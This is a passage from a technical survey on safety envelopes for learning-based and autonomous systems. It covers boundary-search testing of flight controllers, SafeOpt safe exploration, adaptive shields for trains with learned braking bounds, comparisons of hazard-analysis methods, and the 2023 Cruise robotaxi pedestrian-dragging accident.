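Here y is the function's unknown value at that point, σ is the model's uncertainty about it, and α is a constant. The program averages I over the possible values of y under the model and tests the point with the highest average. With α = 0.8, which worked about best in He's trials, a σ of 0.2 gives an ε of 0.16. I is then 0.0256 when y is exactly 0.5 and zero when y is below 0.34 or above 0.66. If σ is only 0.05, the maximum value of I is 0.0016. The rule therefore favours points that are close to the estimated boundary and still uncertain.

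He applied it to a NASA flight controller for a modified F-15 fighter, whose neural network learns in flight to compensate for damage. A simulated run counted as a success if the aircraft remained stable for at least 20 seconds after the damage. Of 32,768 runs with different values of five parameters, 7,992 succeeded. He estimated the boundary from 1,000 initial points and 5,000 that the rule selected. The controller's design implied that the boundary was part of a sphere, so the program only had to find its size and position. Engineers seldom have such information about the boundary's shape for a neural network that processes images.

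*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, studies a network of that kind that helps steer an aircraft down a runway, much like the simulated taxiing aircraft that lost the centreline among skid marks. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple controller steers using these estimates. Each trip down the runway in the X-Plane flight simulator takes about three minutes, so the number of tests matters.

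In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu first varied the aircraft's initial position and heading to find where it could safely start. They counted a run as a failure if the aircraft ever strayed too far from the centreline. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half failed with 40 feet, and none failed with 50 feet, so the envelope depended heavily on the chosen limit. Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right, possibly because of the training data, the camera position or the controller.

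The tool then varied the time of day. At a limit of 40 feet, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those the network had trained on, and later ones contained the aircraft's own shadow. In another experiment, a black square ten pixels wide simulated dirt on the lens. It made little difference in most positions, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could cause the run to fail. A map of these sensitive areas would let a monitor ignore harmless specks, which would otherwise trigger many false alarms.

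In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann turn such findings into rules for a monitor. The aircraft must start inside a simple shape, such as an ellipse, fitted to the safe region. If dirt appears in certain areas, the monitor switches to a second network, which is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. Another rule allows operation from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., even though He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m. They do not report how many failures the finished monitor catches.

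### Boundaries the search can miss

A search near the estimated boundary can miss a second boundary elsewhere. One test used artificial data containing two separate spheres. In two dimensions, the program found the first sphere in all 25 runs but estimated the second correctly in only five. In five dimensions, with 1,000 selected points, it did not recognise the second sphere in any of ten runs. If that sphere had been an unsafe region inside a safe one, engineers would have included it in their safety envelope.

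More tests would help, and so would spreading some of them over the whole space, which He's rule already does to a degree. But this kind of search can't show that no failures remain. The share of failed tests also doesn't measure how often the system would fail in service, because the program concentrates its tests where failures are likely. Estimating the remaining risk requires a different kind of evidence, such as long failure-free operation. Supporters can fairly reply that a hazard analysis doesn't prove that every hazard has been found either, and that a search at least finds failures nobody had thought of.

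A second objection is that testing in simulation finds the simulator's boundary, which may differ from the real system's. *Set Learning for Black-Box Systems via Dual Gaussian Process Control Barrier Functions* lists the usual reasons why simulations differ from reality: omitted dynamics, drifting parameters and varying surroundings. Sharifi and colleagues answer that CARLA is a detailed simulator and that Pylot has also driven a real car. That makes their results more credible but doesn't show that the boundary lies in the same place on a real road. A more modest defence seems stronger, which is that engineers can run only a few real tests and can use a simulated boundary to choose them. For instance, they could drive the real aircraft down a runway with a strip of tape on the camera lens. However, the search can't find problems caused by things the simulator leaves out, such as skid marks.

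Searching on the real machine would avoid this objection, but the methods described so far need failures, and a real failure may destroy the machine or hurt somebody.

### Expanding outwards from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem in patients with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes implanted near the spinal cord can aid rehabilitation, but the best stimulation pattern is unknown and some patterns hurt. Ordinary level-set methods are unacceptable here because they test on both sides of the threshold. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and tests a new one only when the results so far imply that it is safe too.

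Let f(x) be a measure of safety at setting x, which must never fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. From a few noisy measurements, it calculates for every setting a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measured settings and grows with distance from them. The lower confidence bound is ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), where β sets how cautious the bound is. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of x. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

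ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

Even if f is as low at x as the data allow and falls as steeply as it can on the way to x′, it is still above the threshold h at x′. A variant also admits any setting whose own lower confidence bound is above h.

Suppose engineers want to find the best speed for a robot's polishing tool, which vibrates. Let f be the permitted vibration minus the actual vibration, in millimetres, so that h = 0. In this invented example, f changes by at most L = 0.1 mm when the speed changes by one revolution per second.

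- The known safe speed is 10 revolutions per second. Measurements there give a lower bound of 1.0, and 1.0/0.1 = 10, so all speeds up to 20 are safe.
- At 20, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 2 the lower bound is 0.6, which extends the safe set to 26.
- At 26 the lower bound is 0.2, which extends it to 28.
- At 28 the lower bound is 0.05, which extends it only to 28.5.

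The steps shrink as the tool approaches its limit, 29 in this example, and the tests never cross it. SafeOpt also searches for the best setting, so it doesn't always go to the edge. Among the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best, it tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the engineers choose in advance, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually gets as close as the engineers like to the best setting it can safely reach.

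*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the algorithm to drones, starting from controller settings known to be safe. *Failure-Averse Active Learning for Physics-Constrained Systems* reports no failures with a related method for modelling how composite aircraft fuselages deform during manufacture.

### How smooth is smooth enough?

The proof depends on how smooth f is, which the engineers have to know in advance. If the polishing tool's vibration could change by 0.3 millimetres for each revolution per second, the first measurement would justify speeds up to only 13.3 revolutions per second. A test at 20 could then exceed the permitted vibration by 2 millimetres.

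The choice of β needs a further assumption, an upper bound B on a quantity called the RKHS norm, which is large for functions that vary a lot. Sui and colleagues' formula amounts to

β = √(2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ)),

where t is the number of tests, δ is the permitted probability of failure and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about f. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 470. A lower bound 470 standard deviations below the estimate would keep the tool at its starting speed more or less for ever. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), this was usually a constant such as 2. The algorithm then works well, but the theorem no longer covers it.

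Fiedler and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is a tighter formula for β that is usable in practice but still requires a bound on the norm. Nobody knows how to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and bounds that were too low led to significant safety violations in experiments. The second remedy, LoSBO, therefore uses the Gaussian process only to choose tests, and decides what is safe using only L and a limit on the measurement error.

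*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and the error limit are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Like its predecessor, *PACSBO* (2024), its algorithm estimates the norm from data. It deliberately over-estimates the norm and comes with a safety proof. LoSBO still has a practical advantage, because an engineer who has worked with polishing tools may have a sound opinion about how fast vibration can rise with speed, but is unlikely to have one about an RKHS norm.

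*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) also notes that SafeOpt applies where decisions do not change the state of the system. It therefore suits choosing a controller setting before a flight, but not choosing a car's next action in traffic, where each action determines the speed and position from which the car must take the next. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is much harder when decisions change the system's state, and that a safe strategy may not exist.

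Even when all its assumptions hold, SafeOpt may never find a safe region that is separated from its starting point. Suppose the polishing tool resonates at 32 revolutions per second, so it shakes too much between 29 and 35 but runs smoothly above that. If SafeOpt starts below 29, it will stay there, even if the best speed is 45. Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm with the same information could show that the higher speeds are safe, so they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting reachable from the start. Engineers can also supply a second starting point, such as 40, if the manufacturer has already run the tool safely at that speed. Missing a separate safe region sacrifices some performance, whereas if the NASA tool misses a separate boundary, the region behind it may be unsafe.

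## Proved limits whose numbers are learned in operation

The proofs behind following distances and train braking depend on numbers, such as brake strength, that engineers often know only roughly. Cautious guesses make the machine slower than necessary. Several research groups therefore derive the form of the limit by proof, leave the uncertain quantities as parameters, and use measurements to narrow the range of each parameter.

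This approach uses operating data only to estimate the numbers that a proved formula needs. The records of the commuter who follows 15 metres behind another car show how quickly his car slows when he brakes, and a proved formula can turn that figure into a safe distance. The records alone can't show that 15 metres is too short.

### Learning how well a train brakes

The fixed train controller described earlier assumes that the brakes deliver exactly the deceleration B. Feng and colleagues instead write the actual acceleration as

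a = θu + φ,

where u is the commanded acceleration, between −B and A. The factor θ is the strength of the train's response to commands, and φ is a constant push, for instance from a downhill slope. Both are unknown, so the software keeps a lower bound θ_low, an upper bound θ_high and an upper bound φ_high. Under full braking the train then slows by at least

b = θ_low·B − φ_high,

and the loop invariant becomes x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, where e is still the point that the train must not pass.

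Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, with B = 4 m/s². If the engineers initially know only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.4, the guaranteed braking is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 m/s² and the stopping distance is 100 metres. Once measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking is 3.5 m/s² and the stopping distance is 57 metres. With perfect brakes on level track, it would be 50 metres.

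The shield must also check what happens before full braking begins. For each proposed command u, it should assume the largest actual acceleration that the bounds allow. The paper's formula uses θ_high·u + φ_high, which is right when the train speeds up but wrong when it brakes gently, because a weak response then means less braking. With 100 metres left, a one-second cycle, θ_high = 1.2 and the loose bounds above, the formula permits u = −2. If θ is really 0.6 and φ is 0.4, the train slows by only 0.8 m/s² during that second and overruns the limit by almost 12 metres even if it brakes fully afterwards. Using the larger of θ_low·u and θ_high·u would correct the formula. The error is a good reason to check even short formulas by machine. The train is only an introductory example, and the machine-checked proofs cover four case studies with other shields.

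### Why new knowledge may only enlarge the envelope

A train with 60 metres left is inside the envelope if b is 3.5 m/s². If a later calculation could lower b to 2 m/s², the same train would be 40 metres short of a safe stop, with no safe action available. Feng and colleagues therefore require the invariant to be monotone in the bounds, so that tightening a bound can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The software also keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. This is sound as long as θ and φ are constants, because a bound that was true remains true and a looser one adds no information.

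To see how noisy measurements can give valid bounds, consider a second version of the train, which runs on track of unknown and varying slope. The slope adds an acceleration f(x) at position x. The engineers know that f never exceeds F and never changes by more than k per metre. At position xᵢ the train measures ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise, so

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

The noise ηᵢ is unknown, but if it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it exceeds 5.6σ only about once in 100 million readings. Replacing ηᵢ with 5.6σ therefore gives a bound that fails with probability ε ≈ 10⁻⁸. If the software averages n readings with equal weights, the noise allowance shrinks to 5.6σ/√n, but older readings come from further away, so they add more through the k term.

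The best compromise depends on the track and the sensor. In one of Feng and colleagues' settings, σ is 1 m/s² and k is 0.00001 per second squared. The allowance for a single reading is then 5.6 m/s², which is useless because F is only 2.5. Averaging 100 readings reduces the allowance to 0.56, and even a reading from 1,000 metres back adds only 0.01. In another setting, σ is 0.001 and k is 0.002. The allowance for the newest reading is then less than 0.006, but a reading from 30 metres back adds 0.06, so averaging makes the bound worse.

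The shield also has to allow for the slope ahead. With B = 4 and F = 2.5, the guaranteed braking is 1.5 m/s² on any permitted slope, so a train at 20 metres per second can stop within 133 metres. If measurements show that f is at most 0.5 here and k is 0.002, f can't exceed 0.77 anywhere in those 133 metres. The guaranteed braking is then 3.23 m/s², and the train can stop within 62 metres.

### Spending an error budget

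Every such bound has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a long journey. Feng and colleagues therefore set a total, the safety budget, and subtract ε from it each time the software computes a bound from noisy readings. The chance that at least one bound is ever wrong is then at most the total. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps working with the ones it has.

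A separate learned policy decides when to use the budget and how to weight the readings. It may use the location of each reading but not its value, because it could otherwise select the most favourable readings. If each of 20 readings has a 5 per cent chance of being misleadingly favourable, the chance that at least one is misleading is 64 per cent. For a similar reason, the software may use each reading in only one control cycle. The train's later positions depend on earlier readings and so carry some information about their values.

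Feng and colleagues proved that, under these rules, a train that starts inside the envelope stays safe for ever with probability at least one minus the budget. Engineers have to prove only ordinary statements about motion and inequalities, because the framework handles the statistics. The case studies required 32 such proofs. Software completed 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

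### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train controllers in simulation on four tasks, one of which had two kinds of track. They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield. The controllers without an adaptive shield also received the learned bounds as information, so any advantage comes from the shield itself. Scores are averages over three runs. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, before deductions for delay and the like.

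| Task | Score without a shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with an adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

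No controller crashed with either kind of shield, but controllers without a shield still crashed occasionally after training in four of the five settings. The adaptive shield recovered much or all of the performance lost with the fixed shield. On the varied tracks, the learned spending policy scored 9.1 with each sensor. Combining the readings at every step scored 9.6 with the precise sensor and 6.4 with the noisy one. Combining them every 20 steps scored 8.5 with the precise sensor and 8.7 with the noisy one.

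In the river task, the robot does not know where the bridge is and can detect it only at close range with its lamp on. With a fixed shield, the robot never learned enough to cross, and its score of −5.0 equals the penalty for waiting until time ran out. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

In the aircraft task, the controller does not know whether the other pilot follows the rules of the collision-avoidance system. It can receive two independent pieces of evidence about this, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The allowed probability of error per flight is 1 in 10 million, so one piece is not enough. The probability that both are wrong is 1 in 100 million, so when both are favourable, the aircraft can make a gentler manoeuvre.

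The size of the budget and the assumptions about noise both matter. On the varied tracks with the noisy sensor, a budget of 10 per cent per journey led to 124 crashes in training, more than with no shield. This is consistent with the theorem, because a 10 per cent budget over several thousand journeys permits several hundred crashes. With a budget of 1 in 100,000 or less, there were no crashes.

On the single hill, the sensor noise always lay within 0.3 m/s² of zero. If the software uses that fact, an average of 20 readings needs an allowance of about 0.35 m/s² for a one-in-a-million chance of error. Using only the noise's variance is a weaker assumption and easier to defend, but Chebyshev's inequality then gives an allowance of about 39 m/s². This is far above the known maximum slope effect of 3 m/s², so the measurements were useless, and the shield that used Chebyshev's inequality scored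 5.4, no better than the fixed one.

These results are strong evidence that adaptation is worthwhile but weaker evidence of safety, because Feng and colleagues programmed the simulated tracks and sensors to obey the same assumptions as the proofs. The absence of crashes confirms that the software works as designed, but a real railway might not satisfy those assumptions.

### Other ways to divide the fixed from the learned

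Other methods start with different parts of the problem unknown. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) combine Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a Gaussian process that learns how much the real machine's behaviour differs from its equations. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) keep the equations fixed and adapt the shield as a robot discovers obstacles. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities in a model that a monitor uses to estimate risk.

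| Work | Fixed in advance | Learned or discovered later | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Form of the equations, limits on the unknowns, type of noise | Bounds on the unknowns | Safe for ever, with a probability chosen in advance |
| Fisac and colleagues | Approximate equations, forbidden states | Range of the disturbance at each state | Safe if the range is right along the boundary of the envelope |
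| Corsi and colleagues | Equations, limits on disturbances, possible obstacle positions | Which obstacles are present | No collision with a stationary obstacle, and always a permitted action |
| Skurka and colleagues | List of states and possible transitions | Range of each transition's probability | Cautious risk estimates if the true probabilities lie in the ranges |

**A learned disturbance.** Fisac and colleagues treat everything the equations of motion omit as a state-dependent disturbance d(x). During flight, their software subtracts the predicted acceleration from the measured one. A Gaussian process uses these differences to estimate the disturbance at every state, with a margin of error, and the reachability computation then assumes the worst disturbance within that margin. For example, if a drone is falling at 2 m/s and its motors can slow it at 5 m/s², a downward disturbance of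 up to 3 m/s² means it needs 1 metre to stop. If flight data lower that limit to 1 m/s², it needs only half a metre.

Fisac and colleagues also proved that the drone can stay inside an envelope as long as the range is right along that envelope's edge. The value function V from the reachability computation gives the smallest future margin, and for any level α ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ α form an envelope. If measurements near the outer boundary start to contradict the model, the controller can therefore retreat to a smaller envelope where the model still seems reliable.

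They tested this on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground, and it never crashed while it learned. They then switched on a fan, creating a disturbance new to the drone. The software detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the uncertain region. Without that check, the same disturbance could push the drone into the ground even with a robust safety controller running.

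Feng and colleagues object that the guarantees from a Gaussian process depend on its kernel, the function that encodes how smoothly the unknown is likely to vary, and that nobody can realistically validate the choice of kernel by experiment. The objection is fair, and SafeOpt's RKHS norm has a similar problem. A railway engineer can look up how quickly a track's gradient changes but has no comparable source for a kernel. However, a Gaussian process doesn't need a formula for the disturbance, which is useful when the disturbance is as irregular as the airflow under a drone.

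**Discovered obstacles.** Corsi and colleagues' robot sees only a small square around itself. Even on a coarse grid, the square has 400 cells that might contain an obstacle, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to compute a shield for each. The software instead computes one controller per cell in advance, listing every action that avoids an obstacle there. When the robot sees several obstacles, the software permits only the actions that the controllers for all the occupied cells allow. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for instance where one obstacle rules out every turn to the left and another rules out every turn to the right. The software removes such states, then any states from which the robot could no longer avoid them, and repeats until nothing changes. SMOF's consistency check tests for the same conflict, but here the software resolves it while the robot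 is moving.

The robot must also allow for obstacles it can't yet see. The shield treats everything beyond the visible square as forbidden, so the robot can always stay inside the area it has already seen. If newly visible obstacles make a new shield impossible at the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old one until a new one is possible.

In 70 simulated navigation tasks, adapting the shield was up to five times faster than computing a new one. Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. But each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose a new action every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot of this kind would have to move more slowly or use a coarser grid. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, because the shield guarantees that it has a permitted action but not that it makes progress.

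**Learned probabilities.** Skurka and colleagues' monitor only estimates risk, so something else has to decide how to respond. In one of their examples, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor receives only noisy measurements of the vehicles' positions and estimates the probability of a near-collision within the next few steps. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the true state changes at random and produces uncertain observations. Each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within these ranges produces.

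The software learns the ranges from simulated runs before the monitor enters service. Suppose the range for the probability that a vehicle moves from one position to another starts at 0.1 to 0.9, with a weight equal to 10 observations, and the vehicle makes that move on 18 of 90 occasions. The new lower limit is (10 × 0.1 + 18)/(10 + 90) = 0.19, and the upper limit is (10 × 0.9 + 18)/(10 + 90) = 0.27. If the observed frequencies fall outside the old ranges, the software gives the old limits less weight.

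Skurka and colleagues proved that the ranges converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit. But with limited data, a range can easily miss the true value. If the real probability in this example were 0.15, there would be about a one in eight chance of the vehicle moving on 18 or more of 90 occasions. As long as the data stay consistent, the width of the range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N after N observations, whereas chance errors shrink only in proportion to 1/√N. More data therefore don't ensure that the range contains the true value, which it must for the guarantee of caution to hold.

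In the experiments the monitor's estimates were nevertheless conservative, probably because it uses the worst case for every transition at once. In a task where one robot tracks another, the monitor almost always overestimated the risk, while a model with single probabilities underestimated it in nearly half the cases. Results were worse when the researchers withheld some of the variables that define the state. In one such test, a version of snakes and ladders, even the model with probability ranges significantly underestimated some risks. For the largest landing models, with more than 10,000 states, no method came close to the ideal estimate.

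### Does the combination keep the strengths of both routes?

Supporters can fairly argue that this approach keeps the most important advantages of hazard analysis, because each limit still traces back to a named harm and the proof covers speeds and positions that the machine has never visited. Learning the numbers from measurements also removes much of the caution that makes worst-case envelopes frustrating to use.

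But the guarantee still depends on the equations having the right form, and tighter bounds can make an error there more dangerous. Suppose the rails are slippery, so that the train can't slow by more than 2.5 m/s². Under gentle braking it still responds almost perfectly, so the software arrives at the bounds 0.9 and 0.1. At 20 metres per second, the software then calculates that the train will stop within 57 metres, but it needs 80. The original loose bounds would have required 100 metres and kept the train safe. Their wide margin was meant to cover uncertainty about θ and φ, but it also happened to cover the error in the equation until the software used the data to tighten the bounds.

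Assumptions about noise can fail in the same way. If an accelerometer reads 0.3 m/s² too low, averaging thousands of readings narrows the software's estimate around the wrong value. The software may then set the upper limit for φ at 0.1 when φ is really 0.4. With θ at 0.9, the train would then need 62.5 metres to stop instead of 57.

Engineers can guard against both problems by choosing a broader family of equations, such as one in which braking levels off at an unknown maximum, or by adding an allowance for sensor bias. Each addition costs permissiveness, and the train would have to brake hard at least once to learn its maximum. A sensible compromise might be to set a floor under the safety margin that no amount of data can remove. (Detecting during operation that the equations themselves have become wrong is a separate problem.)

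The measurements also can't add a hazard that the engineers left out of the model. The train's data can show how well it brakes, and a lamp can reveal where a bridge is, only because the model already included those quantities. If a lorry is standing on a level crossing 30 metres before the point e, better estimates of θ and φ only let the train approach it faster.

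## What hazard lists and normal data leave out

The lorry on the level crossing is an unknown unsafe situation for the train's engineers, a danger that nobody has identified. Supporters of learning from data rightly complain that analysts list only what they can imagine, and supporters of hazard analysis rightly reply that records of normal operation can't contain accidents that haven't happened yet. The practical questions are how much each method misses and whether both miss the same things.

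### Several analyses of one system

Nobody has a complete list of a car's hazards, so an analysis can't be checked against one. A partial substitute is to apply several methods to the same system and compare the results. Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, did this for automatic emergency braking. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), engineers consider how each part could fail and what would follow. In FRAM (functional resonance analysis), they look for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several functions coincide. Sun and Li judged the methods using a theory of how people come to accept a technology, so their comparison concerns which method suits engineers rather than how many hazards each one misses.

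Hazard counts are available for a similar system, a forward collision-avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, in about the same time. Only 13 appeared on both lists, so the two methods found 30 in total and each missed more than a quarter of them. Some of the difference comes from wording, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. Some may also come from the analysts, because a different researcher led each analysis.

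*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Using 21 students reduced the influence of each individual, and they analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took these inexperienced analysts longer.

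Even an expert analysis used as a benchmark may be incomplete. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a published STPA of emergency braking as a baseline for ChatGPT. That STPA omits the method's last two steps, which identify causes and derive the safety requirements that an envelope needs.

Comparing hazard lists can't reveal a hazard that all of them lack. Hospitals can also check their lists against incident records. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares the failures FMEA teams had listed for two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 usable reports, 13 described failures of a kind the teams had identified. Of the other nine, seven concerned omitted doses and two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

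A missed dose is an ordinary failure. "No" is one of HAZOP's standard guide words, and applying it to "give the dose" would have identified this failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result in lung radiotherapy, where the local FMEA had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 recorded incidents.

In both hospitals, more than a third of the incidents were of kinds the analysts had left out. The samples are small, and results on drug errors are only a rough guide to how well engineers would analyse a car. A second team might have produced a different list. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier work found that some of these methods had low reliability in healthcare. Still, the omissions are evidence that hazard analysis misses more than freak events.

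### A pedestrian under the car

An accident in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 is a test of both routes. It involved a car driving with nobody inside, operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

According to Exponent, a pedestrian crossed in front of the robotaxi against the signal and stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 35 km/h, and she landed in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked late, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

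Cruise's engineers had anticipated much of this. They expected collisions with people, and the software cautiously treated any object other than a vehicle as a person when it chose what to do after an impact. The choice was therefore unaffected when the software stopped consistently classifying her as a pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would pull out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending partly on the side of the impact.

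The software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. It therefore chose to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not register this because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map.

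The robotaxi's design did not account for a collision between two other road users. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them. The software checked each path against the robotaxi's route but did not check whether the two paths would meet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical".

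Neither investigation evaluated Cruise's wider safety process, so we can only infer what a good hazard analysis would have found. It probably wouldn't have listed this exact chain of events. But in STPA, analysts consider whether giving each command could itself create a hazard. For the command "pull over after a collision", one obvious hazard is that somebody could be under the car, and an analyst can identify it without imagining the Nissan's role in the crash.

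Much then depends on how the engineers turn the answer into a limit. Cruise had something close to "Stay put after a frontal impact with a person", which failed because the software didn't classify the impact as frontal. "Stay put after contact with anything other than a vehicle, until a person has looked" would have required the car only to detect a collision and classify the object as something other than a vehicle. The car had detected a collision and was treating the object as a person, so it met both conditions.

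In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman favours a rule of this kind, arguing that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. The stricter rule would have made the system somewhat less permissive. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets before, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged the designers to make cars clear the lane by themselves.

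### Three gaps in normal data

An envelope learned from the fleet's ordinary driving would have had different weaknesses, the first being that the data would probably lack rare events. Cruise estimated that its defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of no such collision in five million miles is between about 61 and 95 per cent.

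NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation, lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which ended in a collision. Five collisions provide very little data for learning how a car normally behaves after hitting somebody.

Records also make a risky habit look normal for as long as it causes no harm. The robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. Its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Because 1,108 of the 1,113 recorded conflicts ended without contact, an envelope learned from them could easily have included such acceleration, and each further success would have made it look more normal.

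The antibiotic records show a similar pattern. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* found that staff had reported only "no harm" or "minor harm" from incidents, while the FMEA teams had scored the corresponding failures as high as major injury. The teams may have overestimated the severity, or the patients may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from the incident reports alone.

The remaining gap makes an envelope too small. The robotaxi had a bicycle lane to its right, behind flexible posts. If the lane was empty, driving through the posts may have been the safest option in the last second. Cars don't do this in ordinary driving, so an envelope of normal states would have excluded it. The gap also matters outside emergencies, and is why the domain that Christensen and colleagues learned rejected so many permitted aircraft states.

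Even so, a check for abnormal behaviour finally stopped the robotaxi. As the car dragged the pedestrian, its left rear wheel rotated out of step with the other three. When the difference grew large enough, the software registered a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check did not depend on recognising a pedestrian. Tiwari and colleagues' algorithm learns this type of relation between wheels from ordinary driving, although Cruise's engineers may well have written this check by hand. But the software did not register the fault until four seconds after the car had moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

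An envelope of normal states might also have raised an alarm when the Nissan struck the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by starting to brake as late as 0.78 seconds before contact, although its summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But an alarm helps only if the car brakes, and a car that brakes hard at every unusual event in the next lane will cause other crashes.

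In this accident the two routes missed different things. Hazard analysis could have ruled out the second movement in advance, and a check for normal behaviour cut it short even though nobody had foreseen the cause. One accident can't show how often the routes complement each other like this, but it is a reason not to choose between them by asking which one misses less.

### Can anyone list what happens on an open road?

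Sceptics doubt that engineers can close these gaps. Koopman argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to the vast majority of mishaps that others start, and that the chances for disastrous decisions "seem numerous" in situations its designers consider unforeseeable. He also warns against letting developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. Cruise's chief executive called the collision an "edge case", which was probably accurate, but the description did not help prevent another.

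The more kinds of surprise there are, the less of the danger engineers can remove by fixing the ones they have met. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car meets a surprise it can't handle once every million miles. If there are ten equally common kinds, each occurs once every 10 million miles, and after 100 million miles engineers will almost certainly have met all ten and can fix them. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurs once every 10 billion miles. After the same 100 million miles, engineers will have met about 100 kinds, and fixing those will remove 1 per cent of the danger. If Koopman is right, real roads are closer to the second case.

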